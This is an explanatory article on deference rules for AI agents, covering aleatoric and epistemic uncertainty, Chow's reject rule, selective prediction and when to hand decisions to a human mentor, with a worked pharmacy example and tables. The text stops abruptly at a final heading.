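# When an agent should hand control to a mentor if its uncertainty cannot be reliably split into reducible and irreducible parts

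## Handing control to a mentor: terms and a worked example

Deferral means that an automated system passes a decision to someone else. For example, online platforms use software to remove posts that plainly break the rules and have human moderators screen the rest. The *agent* is the system that acts, and the *mentor* is the person or system that can take over or answer a question. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses "mentor" for a human, or a policy already known to be safe, that selects the action when the agent requests it. Other authors call the mentor an "expert", "oracle" or "human".

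A *deference rule* specifies whether an agent should act or hand over control, given what it knows. Asking the mentor can prevent mistakes, but it takes up the mentor's time and delays the decision, so an agent that asks about everything saves nobody any work. A common proposal is to ask when the agent's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and to act when it comes from chance, which requires the agent to tell the two apart.

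AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes a working example, a chatbot called Doctronic that renews prescriptions for Utah residents. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. Then it either renews it or transfers the patient to a doctor at the company's telehealth service. Part of the deference rule is a fixed list. The pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. For the covered medicines, the system is designed to escalate uncertain cases to physicians, but "uncertain" can mean two different things.

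### Chance and ignorance

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is uncertainty due to chance. The standard example is a coin flip, because even someone who knows the coin is fair can't predict how it will land. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin flip, but can look it up in a dictionary.

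Most real predictions involve both reducible and irreducible uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin someone has just handed you. You don't know whether it is biased after a handful of flips, and although you know the bias well after a thousand, the next flip is still just as random.

Comparing these uncertainties with the penalty for asking requires a common unit, and expected loss is a convenient one. Loss can be any measure of how bad an outcome is. The simplest is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, which makes expected loss the probability of error. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) defines uncertainty this way, as the loss an agent expects from its best action given its beliefs. This definition gives the variance when the loss is squared error and Shannon entropy when it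 is logarithmic.

Three quantities follow, and Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, give the formal versions:

- **T**, total uncertainty, is the agent's expected loss if it acts alone.
- **A**, aleatoric uncertainty, is the expected loss that would remain if the agent knew the true distribution of outcomes given its inputs.
- **E**, epistemic uncertainty or *regret*, is the extra expected loss the agent suffers because it does not know that distribution.

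By construction, T = A + E. The agent can't observe A directly, so Franc and Paplham average over the distributions the agent still considers possible, weighting each by its probability given the training data.

We can check the definitions with the coin, using a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. If you know the coin is fair, T is 0.5, all of it aleatoric. If you know nothing about the coin and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable, you still guess wrong half the time, so T is still 0.5. But someone who knew the bias would always call the likelier side and, averaged over all possible biases, would be wrong a quarter of the time. So A is 0.25 and E is 0.25. The total is the same in both cases, but the split is different. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this pair of coins to show that you can't tell the two cases apart from a single predicted probability of heads, which is one half in both.

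T is an expectation under the agent's own beliefs, and Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that such an expectation may not match the agent's actual error rate. An overconfident agent's T is too low. A is irreducible only relative to a given set of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of objects that overlap when the agent measures one feature but separate cleanly when it also measures a second. The uncertainty caused by the overlap is aleatoric as long as the agent has only the first measurement.

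### The comparison rule

The other half of the problem concerns the mentor. Write **M** for the mentor's loss, the expected loss if the mentor decides instead, and **c** for the cost of asking: what a handover costs in time, attention or delay, in the same units as loss. The agent makes one choice per decision. If it acts, the expected loss is T, and if it hands over, the expected loss is M + c. Minimizing expected loss therefore takes two lines:

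hand over when M + c < T,

that is, when **T − M > c**.

The left-hand side, T minus M, is the *gain from handing over*. When decisions don't affect one another, applying the rule to each one also minimizes the total.

Several papers use versions of this comparison. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) define a joint loss that counts the agent's error when the agent predicts, and the mentor's error plus an optional fee for asking when it defers. They prove that when the fee is zero, the best policy defers whenever the mentor is at least as likely to be right as the agent's best guess. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) state that when there is a fee, asking is worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss exceeds it. Cohen and Hutter's agent, which acts over a long sequence of steps, makes a similar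 comparison while uncertain about both the world and the mentor. It samples one plausible model of each, estimates how well the mentor would do, and defers if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case estimate by a random margin.

M depends on how the agent uses the mentor's answer. Montreuil and colleagues describe a weather model that tracks daily temperature changes but always forecasts too high. The uncorrected forecast may not be worth the fee. An agent that has learned to subtract the bias gets much more from the same forecast, so M is lower for that agent.

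The rule contains T but not its two parts. A little algebra shows where the parts can still matter:

T − M = E + (A − M).

If the mentor works from the same inputs as the agent and knows the true distribution of outcomes, then M equals A, the bracket is zero, and the gain is exactly E. This assumption is the most favorable one for the advice to ask when epistemic uncertainty is high, and the advice is correct under it. If instead M is the same for every input, the gain rises and falls with T, and the agent can hand over control whenever its expected loss exceeds a fixed threshold, a rule that goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow. In all other cases, when to hand over depends on how M varies from input to input.

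### Four requests at a pharmacy

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a pharmacy agent can fill a request or pass it to a pharmacist. The penalty is 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a right one, and 0.05 for asking the pharmacist, so interrupting the pharmacist is as bad as a five per cent chance of a mistake.

| Request | A | E | T | M | Gain (T − M) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
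| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 | act |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 | hand over |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.26 | hand over |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | −0.03 | act |

Request 1 is an online renewal of a common medicine. The agent has seen thousands like it and knows that, for patients with this record, the obvious decision is wrong about three times in ten. The agent should still act on its own, because the pharmacist would see the same record and do no better, so interrupting them would bring little or no benefit.

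Request 2 involves a medicine that the agent has rarely seen. The request has a nearly certain answer, which the pharmacist knows and the agent doesn't. Handing over control reduces the expected loss from 0.22 to 0.07, which includes the loss from asking.

Request 3 has the same record and medicine as request 1, except that the patient is standing at the counter. The agent knows as much about the outcome as it did in request 1, but the pharmacist can see the patient's swollen ankles, ask a question and get the decision right nineteen times in twenty.

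Request 4 looks to the agent just like request 2. This time the medicine is also new to the pharmacist, who would be wrong slightly more often than the agent. Handing over control would make things worse even if it were free.

Requests 1 and 3 have the same A and E but call for opposite choices. So do requests 2 and 4. A rule that uses only A and E must make the same choice for both requests in a pair, so it gets exactly two of the four right. Better estimates of A and E would not help, because the values in the table are already exact.

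If one request of each type arrives, the best choices give a total expected loss of 0.70. Asking only when E is high hands over requests 2 and 4, for a total of 0.99. Asking only when A is high (or when T is high, which gives the same choices here) hands over requests 1 and 3, for a total of 0.89. Never asking gives 1.06 and always asking gives 0.82, so in this example always asking is better than either selective rule. Other numbers could change that ranking, but all four policies lose more than the best choices as long as the two requests in each pair have the same A and E and call for opposite choices.

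The missing input is M, and Doctronic's evidence from Utah shows how easily it is overlooked. The company told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, Becker's Hospital Review reports. This average rate of agreement gives neither T nor M for any particular request, and a case in which the system and the physician make the same mistake counts as a match.

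The example ignores learning. An agent that keeps the pharmacist's answer to request 2 may be able to handle the next such request alone, so the handover is worth more than 0.20. This extra value depends on E, because more data can reduce E but not A. An agent that faces many similar decisions therefore has a reason to distinguish E from A. Cohen and Hutter's agent learns from its mentor's choices in this way, and they prove that the probability of its asking falls towards zero over time. But learning doesn't help with requests 1 and 3, where E is already almost zero, and an agent that can't tell those two requests apart will keep making the same mistake.

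### What the mentor can see

Request 3 depends on *side information*, meaning facts the mentor can see and the agent cannot. This information allows M to fall below A. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a simplified medical example. A model receives a summary of the patient's vital signs. For each value of the summary, two outcomes are equally likely, so the model's best guess is wrong half the time however much data it has. The patient's spoken medical history, which only a human expert can collect, determines which outcome is correct. In that design, the expert passes the history to the model and the model decides, so M is the model's expected loss after it receives the history, which is zero in this example.

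*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a way to detect side information. If a physician can tell better than chance which patients with identical chest X-rays have a collapsed lung, the physician must know something that the X-rays do not contain. Identical X-rays almost never occur, so the method groups patients among whom no model of a chosen type has much predictive power, and tests whether the physicians' judgments help predict the outcome within each group. In the paper's X-ray task, human judgment could improve the prediction for nearly 30% of patients, even though the physicians did not beat the algorithms on average. Someone who compared only average error rates would have concluded that the physicians were never worth asking. The test on groups is looser than the test on identical images, because a physician can also pass it by reading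 a pattern in the image that the models fail to learn. In that case, part of the physician's advantage belongs to E.

To account for side information, the agent has to judge the value of facts it doesn't have, which Mozannar and Sontag call the hard part of the task. The agent can use a record of the mentor's past decisions, or a fact about the situation, such as whether the patient is in the shop.

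### What deference rules condition on

Few agents can observe T and M directly, so practical rules use other quantities instead. Chow's rule uses the agent's total expected loss. Learned deferral uses a model of the mentor's errors, fitted to examples of the mentor's decisions. Conformal prediction turns any score into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, and a rule built on it checks whether the set holds more than one action. Some language-model agents use the value of asking, which is how much an answer would improve what they do next. Rules for dangerous settings use the risk of harm that no later decision can repair. Where mentors are scarce, the rule depends on how many cases they have time to take. A rule that asks only when regret, E, is high needs a *decomposition*, a formula that splits a model's total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate. ICLR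 Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reports that the two estimates tend to rise and fall together, which makes the split difficult in practice.

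## Can current methods separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty?

Current methods can't separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty reliably enough for an agent to decide, case by case, when to ask for help. Their estimates of reducible uncertainty are usually somewhat informative, but they often also vary with irreducible uncertainty, and they can fall to zero in situations the agent has never met.

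### The entropy decomposition

The most widely used method splits the entropy of the agent's prediction. *Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For an outcome that happens with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and highest, at log 2 (about 0.693), when p is one half. It equals T when the loss is logarithmic and the agent's beliefs are correct.

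To split the entropy, the agent needs several plausible predictions instead of one. A common source is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that developers train on the same task from different random starting weights. The split is then

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information.

The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the uncertainty that remains if you pick one member and believe it. The mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much the members disagree, or equivalently how much you would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which member is right.

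Two ensembles of two members show how the formula works:

| Members' probabilities | Average prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy (estimate of A) | Mutual information (estimate of E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both ensembles predict one half, so their total entropy is the same. In the first, each member is fairly sure of its answer but the members contradict each other, so more than half of the total is epistemic. In the second, the members agree that the outcome is a coin flip, so all of it is aleatoric. With a loss of 1 for a wrong guess, T is 0.5 for both ensembles, while E is 0.4 for the first and 0 for the second. An agent that asks when E is high would hand over control in the first case and act in the second.

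The second row is ambiguous, though. Members will agree on 0.5 if they have seen thousands of fair coin flips, or if they have all learned to answer 0.5 when they have no information. The mutual information is zero in both cases, because each member's entropy is already log 2, the most the total entropy can be.

### Tests on known data

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the usual starting point, covers nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty. Eighteen were tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers started from a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained each method for 50 passes through the data and repeated the final runs with five random seeds. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions, whose uncertainty the entropy formula can split into reducible and irreducible parts.

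For all twelve, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both estimates put the images in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. At the upper end of this range, an agent that hands over the images with the highest epistemic estimates would choose nearly the same images if it used the aleatoric estimates instead.

Some of this correlation is real, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous training images, so a network's epistemic uncertainty about them is also higher. Mucsányi and colleagues put the unavoidable part at 0.45 or less, but they calculated it from the models' own epistemic estimates. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the true A and E on another image set, which has about fifty human labels per image. A high correlation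 between the estimates therefore doesn't prove that a method has failed.

A better test is to change one kind of uncertainty and check whether the estimate of the other stays still. This is the *orthogonality* test of de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. It has two parts:

- **Less data.** They retrain the model on anything from 1% to 100% of the data. With less data, the epistemic estimate should rise along with the error rate, and the aleatoric estimate should not change.
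- **Noisier labels.** They shuffle between 0% and 100% of the training labels. With more noise, the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should not change.

On four small datasets, the entropy estimates usually tracked the right kind of uncertainty but also responded to the wrong kind. On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate from an ensemble trained from scratch did better. It rose as the data shrank, and its correlation with errors caused by label noise was only 0.015. The aleatoric estimate failed, since its correlation with errors caused by having less data was 0.947. A rule that thresholds E uses only the epistemic estimate, so the ImageNet result is the best evidence that the decomposition can work for such a rule.

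Two things limit how far a deference rule can rely on these estimates to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on a smaller image set, each estimate correlated above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure. Mucsányi and colleagues also used a pretrained network for ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. The test also measures averages over a dataset, whereas an agent has to decide about one input at a time.

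Checking estimates for single inputs requires knowing each input's true A and E. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from random functions with a known amount of noise, so that the true values were available. It tested 17 methods on predicting a number. The rank correlation between estimate and truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, so even the best method only roughly ordered inputs by E.

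The same experiment shows one reason for the errors. E arises because several functions may still fit the data, and because the agent's prediction may differ from the best prediction that the data allow. Most methods measure only the first source. If every member of an ensemble is too simple to fit the data, for example, the members can agree closely on a wrong answer. The resulting loss is part of E, and a mentor could prevent it, but disagreement between the members does not measure it. However, Wizgall and colleagues found the two estimates less entangled than the 2024 benchmark had suggested, at least when they counted only the first source as epistemic.

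Changing how a model is trained can also help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes models in which one part learns to predict the model's reducible errors and another learns how ambiguous each example is. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two uncertainty estimates on five benchmarks. The method needs training data that show which examples are ambiguous, and many tasks have no such data.

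### Uncertainty that more of the same data can't reduce

Even if an agent had the correct mutual information, the agent wouldn't know what would reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example.

Each input X is 0 or 1, and all the training data lie at X = 0. A hidden bit, J, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At X = 0 the label is a fair coin flip, independent of J. At X = 1 the label equals J. The agent has to predict the label at X = 1.

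1. At first the agent gives each label a probability of one half, so the total entropy is log 2.
2. Someone who knew J would predict the label with certainty. The aleatoric part is therefore 0, and the mutual information between J and the label is the full log 2.
3. The agent now receives a million more training examples. They are all coin flips at X = 0, which are equally probable whatever J is, so the agent's belief about J stays at one half and the mutual information stays at log 2.
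4. Finally the agent sees a single label at X = 1. That label is J, so the mutual information falls to 0.

Textbooks describe epistemic uncertainty both as the mutual information and as the part that more training data would remove. In this example, the first description makes all of the uncertainty epistemic and the second makes none of it epistemic. No classification can satisfy both. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a source of data, and splits it into three parts:

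- *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even if the agent learns J.
- *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data of the kind the agent already gets.
- *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from somewhere else, such as a label at X = 1.

The example is extreme because the training data never include X = 1. If X = 1 in a small share of records, the agent eventually learns J, but it learns almost nothing about J from n records unless that share is at least about 1 in n. For instance, ten thousand records are far too few for an agent to learn much about a situation that occurs once in a million.

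### Why an ensemble can agree when no member knows

Ensembles are a common way to estimate the mutual information, and Young shows two ways the estimate can be wrong. The first appears in a noisier version of the example, where the label at X = 1 equals J nine times out of ten. The true mutual information is then 0.368, as in the first row of the table above. In an ensemble that correctly represented the agent's uncertainty, half of the members would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1, as in that row.

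Training can remove the disagreement between ensemble members even when reducible uncertainty remains. Young considers networks trained on many simulated tasks, each with its own hidden bit. The label at X = 1 is usually 1 in half of the tasks and usually 0 in the other half. Because a network can't distinguish the two kinds of task, predicting 0.5 gives the lowest average loss. Every member learns to predict 0.5, so the disagreement disappears. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, the estimated mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The ensemble therefore matched the second row of the table, although it should have matched the first.

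The other failure affects networks with more weights than training examples. Such a network can fit its data exactly in many ways. Training changes only the combinations of weights that the data constrain and leaves the others at their random starting values. For a linear model, Young derives the variance of the ensemble's predictions at a new input x:

ensemble variance = α² × ‖Px‖².

The ensemble's variance at an input x is α²‖Px‖², where α is the spread of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that the training inputs don't cover. If the true weights come from a distribution with spread τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble's estimate is off by a factor of (α/τ)². A developer who doubles α quadruples the agent's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty without changing anything about the task.

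The two failures affect a deference rule differently. When the members converge on one answer, the agent loses the signal altogether. When the starting weights set the scale of the estimate, the linear formula still ranks inputs correctly, because both variances grow with ‖Px‖². An agent that asks about the most uncertain tenth of its cases would therefore still choose the right ones, but an agent that compares the estimate with a fixed threshold for asking could ask far too often or hardly ever.

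Young's experiments are small and synthetic, and real ensembles fall somewhere between these two situations. The experiments show that disagreement can fail in these ways but don't measure how often it does. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models, which predict how an environment will change when an agent acts. Close to the training data, disagreement between five copies of a network had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the prediction error. Farther away, where an agent is more likely to need a mentor, the correlation was 0.027.

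Results can also depend on the setup. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) tested Flipout, a method that makes a network's weights random. Flipout gave zero epistemic uncertainty for all the ambiguous face photographs they selected, so an agent that relied on this estimate would never have asked the mentor about them. With different settings, Flipout had the best average score on the four small datasets in the orthogonality test.

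### Reducible by this mentor

A mentor is a different source of data from the agent's training set. In Young's example, a mentor who has seen a label at X = 1 can remove all the uncertainty with one answer, while a mentor who has only seen cases at X = 0 can't remove any. The agent's mutual information is log 2 in both cases. When an agent is deciding whether to ask a mentor, it therefore has to count uncertainty as reducible only if that mentor can reduce it.

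This also applies to uncertainty that is aleatoric for the agent. De Jong and colleagues recommend asking a human about an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar, and taking a new picture when the object is hidden. This is good advice if the human sees only the same picture as the agent. But they also point out that users of decision-support systems often have side information, and someone standing next to the object may not need a new picture.

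Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) make a related argument that whether a chatbot's uncertainty is reducible depends on what the chatbot is allowed to do next. If a user asks when a film came out without naming a country, the answer is uncertain however much the chatbot knows about films. This uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot must answer immediately and reducible if it can ask which country the user means.

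Kirchhof and colleagues also show that researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose an agent has narrowed its plausible models down to two, one in which the outcome is certain to happen and one in which it is certain not to. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would say it is at its maximum. Others, who define it by how many models remain plausible, would say it is almost at its minimum because only two are left. The agent doesn't need to settle this dispute before deciding whether to ask. Asking removes all of the expected loss if the mentor knows which model is true, and none of it if the mentor has no idea. The expected loss this mentor can remove is T − M, the gain from handing over.

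### Missed and wasted handovers

Suppose the pharmacy agent asks whenever its estimate of E is above 0.05, the loss from interrupting the pharmacist. This is the right rule for requests 1 and 2, where the pharmacist's expected loss equals A.

The table below shows what happens when the agent still has the right T but splits it wrongly.

| Estimate of E | Request 1 (renewal) | Request 2 (rare medicine) | Total expected loss |
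|---|---|---|---|
| exact | act | hand over | 0.38 |
| near zero for both | act | act | 0.53 |
| too high for both | hand over | hand over | 0.42 |
| above 0.05 only for request 1 | hand over | act | 0.57 |

An ensemble whose members have all converged on the same answers produces the second row, where the agent fails to hand over request 2, for a loss of 0.15. Starting weights with too wide a spread can produce the third row, where the agent wastes the pharmacist's time on request 1, for a loss of 0.04. The last row can occur when the estimate of E rises and falls with T. Since T is 0.31 for request 1 and 0.22 for request 2, the estimate is higher for request 1, and no threshold lets the agent hand over request 2 without also handing over request 1.

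Over all four requests, however, the wrong split in the last row does better than the exact one. An agent that hands over request 1 also hands over request 3, because this rule treats them the same, and request 3 is where the pharmacist helps most. A more accurate estimate of E can therefore make the agent's decisions worse if the rule doesn't include M.

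## Chow's rule: hand over when the expected loss is high

An agent that can't reliably split its uncertainty can use the total instead. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. If every rejection carries the same penalty, the system should reject an input exactly when its expected loss from classifying that input exceeds the penalty.

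### The rule and its proof

Write ε for the price of a rejection, and let a(x) be 1 if the agent acts on input x and 0 if it hands over. The expected loss at x is

a(x) T(x) + (1 − a(x)) ε = ε + a(x) (T(x) − ε).

The agent can't change the first term on the right, so only the second matters. If T(x) is below ε, the second term is negative when the agent acts, so acting reduces the loss. If T(x) is above ε, acting increases the loss and the agent should hand over. If they are equal, it makes no difference. The choice for one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, so the best choice for each input also gives the lowest average. The rule is therefore:

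hand over when **T(x) > ε**.

The proof uses only the sum of A and E. An input with A = 0.30 and E = 0.01 gets the same treatment as one with A = 0.01 and E = 0.30, because the agent's expected loss on either is 0.31 if it acts and ε if it hands over.

The classical version assumes the system knows the true distribution of outcomes, so E is zero and T equals A. Franc and Paplham show that the same rule is best for an agent that has learned from limited data, as long as T averages over every distribution the agent still considers possible.

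When a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, T is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest answer, so the agent hands over when that probability is below 1 − ε. The agent doesn't need an exact value for T. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a loss of 0.2 for handing over. Once the agent knows that one answer has a probability above 0.8, it should give that answer, whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

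An error in the estimate changes the agent's decision when it moves the estimate across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which can correct for an agent that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others.

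### Uncertainty and expected loss

Developers often threshold the entropy of a prediction, or its top probability, instead of T. Neither contains the cost of an error.

Suppose the pharmacy agent must decide whether to renew two prescriptions, one for a skin cream and one for a blood thinner. It assigns a 98% probability to renewal being right in each case. A wrong decision carries a loss of 1 for the cream and 100 for the blood thinner. The pharmacist would be wrong about one time in a thousand with either medicine, and asking carries a loss of 0.05, as before.

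| Medicine | Top probability | Entropy | Cost of an error | T | M + c | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | 0.98 | 0.098 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.051 | act |
| Blood thinner | 0.98 | 0.098 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.150 | hand over |

An agent that uses a threshold on entropy or top probability must either hand over both requests or act on both. Handing over both wastes 0.031 on the cream, while acting on both loses an extra 1.85 on the blood thinner.

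T also depends on which actions are available. Suppose wrongly renewing the blood thinner carries a loss of 100, but refusing a safe renewal carries a loss of only 1. Refusing is the wrong decision 98% of the time, but its expected loss is 0.98, compared with 2 for renewing. T is the expected loss of the best action, so it falls to 0.98, although the prediction and its entropy haven't changed. The agent should still ask the pharmacist, but refuse if the pharmacist is away.

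*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) takes this approach with language models. It estimates how confident the model is in an answer, then uses expected loss to decide whether the model should answer or abstain.

### Selective prediction

Chow's rule needs a price, and many developers can't name one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot, where it is hard to say how the cost of disengaging compares with the cost of a mistake. *Selective prediction* replaces the price with a target for one of two quantities:

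- **Coverage** is the share of inputs on which the agent acts alone.
- **Selective risk** is the agent's average loss on those inputs.

For example, an agent might receive 100 requests, with a 1% chance of error on 60 of them, 10% on 30 and 40% on the other 10. If it decides all 100, its error rate is 7.6%. If it hands over the hardest 10, coverage falls to 90% and the error rate to 4%. If it also hands over the middle 30, coverage is 60% and the error rate 1%. Researchers plot selective risk against coverage as a *risk-coverage curve*, which lets them compare uncertainty scores without deciding how bad a handover is relative to an error.

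Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule is a threshold on T whether a developer sets a penalty for handing over, caps the selective risk or requires a minimum coverage. Only the value of the threshold and the treatment of inputs that fall exactly on it differ.

The threshold can be higher than the target. In the example above, an agent with a 4% target acts on the middle 30 requests, where it is wrong 10% of the time, because the 60 easy ones bring down its average error rate. A patient whose request is in the middle group still faces a 10% chance of error.

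Franc and colleagues also show that the agent only needs a score that ranks inputs in the same order as T. An agent whose confidence is too high everywhere can therefore still make good choices, if someone sets its threshold by checking its errors on labelled examples. Paplhám and colleagues consider a developer who caps the average regret as well as the selective risk. The best score then gives E at least as much weight as A, and in the extreme case the rule thresholds E alone.

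### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold may give few errors on a sample by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv account for this with a method that works for any trained classifier and any confidence score. The developer supplies m labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on, a target error rate, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

1. Sort the examples by confidence and put a threshold in the middle.
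2. Count the errors among the examples above the threshold.
3. Calculate an upper bound, b, on the true error rate for inputs above the threshold.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold so that the agent acts on more inputs. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, halving the range each time, for k = log₂ m steps, rounded up.

If n examples lie above the threshold and the classifier gets e of them wrong, b is the solution of

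Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer when the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, the probability of a result this good would be below δ/k. The method divides δ by k because each threshold it tests adds another chance of a misleadingly low error count.

The bound requires a lot of data when the target is low. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, k is 13. Even if the classifier made no errors above the threshold, it would need about 940 examples there to bring b down to 1%.

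Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classification with δ = 0.001. These are their results for a target of 2%, using a VGG-16 network for the two CIFAR collections of small photographs and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| Task | Error rate on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1.5% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1.9% | 21% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 1.6% | 26% |
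| ImageNet, five guesses | 1.9% | 59% |

The error rate stayed below the target every time, but the mentor's share of the work ranged from 15% to 79%. The method controls errors on the inputs the agent keeps, but it does not control the number of handovers, which depends on the quality of the classifier and its score.

The score in these tests was the network's top probability. The researchers also tried a score closer to an epistemic estimate, which measured how much the prediction varied when they switched off parts of the network at random. The two scores did almost equally well on the CIFAR images. On ImageNet with one guess, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with top probability and more than 20% with the variation score. This is some evidence against replacing a simple estimate of total uncertainty with a measure of disagreement when the aim is to avoid errors.

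### Language models and unfamiliar data

Work on language models uses much the same method. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target.

A valid threshold is little use if the score is poor, because the agent then has to hand over nearly everything. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares several scores for small Qwen models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model could answer only 0.9% at a 10% error rate when the score was the average log-likelihood of its answer, but 46.3% when the score came from the model checking its own answer.

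The advantage didn't carry over to TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. At 80% coverage, self-checking gave an error rate of 39.5%, compared with 37.5% for another simple score, the summed log-likelihood of the answer. A developer therefore has to test a score on the task where the agent will use it.

The guarantee also requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests small language models that pick out names in financial text when this condition fails. On familiar text, a model with half a billion parameters made an error in 34.3% of sentences. When it kept only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence, it made an error in fewer than 2% of those.

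On somewhat different text, 58.8% of sentences contained an error, and the rate was still about 15–25% at low coverage. A threshold that gave a 2% error rate on the familiar text would probably have let through many times more errors here. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and it was not possible to find a usefully large group of correct ones with any score.

When the agent is wrong 95% of the time, it should hand over almost everything to any mentor who does much better. A threshold achieves this only if the agent's confidence falls along with its accuracy, and how far it falls depends on which confidence score is used. In a check with a model three times as large, the probability of the whole output became less informative as the text changed. Agreement between repeated answers held up best, although this larger model was trained only once.

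*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) treats deployment as a series of changing distributions and aims to keep the selective risk below a target in each. It relies on labelled batches that may arrive after each change. The mentor's answers can't supply all of these labels because they cover only the cases where the agent's confidence was low, so someone also has to check a sample of the cases the agent decided alone.

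### The fixed price

Chow's rule treats a handover as a fixed expense, whatever happens next. But after a handover the mentor makes a decision, which may be wrong, so the price of handing over is

ε = M + c.

A fixed ε therefore assumes that the mentor is equally good at every input, or that any differences in M cancel differences in the cost of asking. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with an ε that may vary from input to input. The proof still works because it considers one input at a time. With ε(x) = M(x) + c, the rule becomes T − M > c.

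The four pharmacy requests show how the assumption can increase loss. The pharmacist's average loss on them is 0.155, so the fixed loss for handing over would be 0.205. The agent's expected loss is higher than that on all four requests, so Chow's rule hands them all over. The total loss is then 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the best choices, and no other threshold on T gives a lower total than 0.82.

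### When confidence is enough

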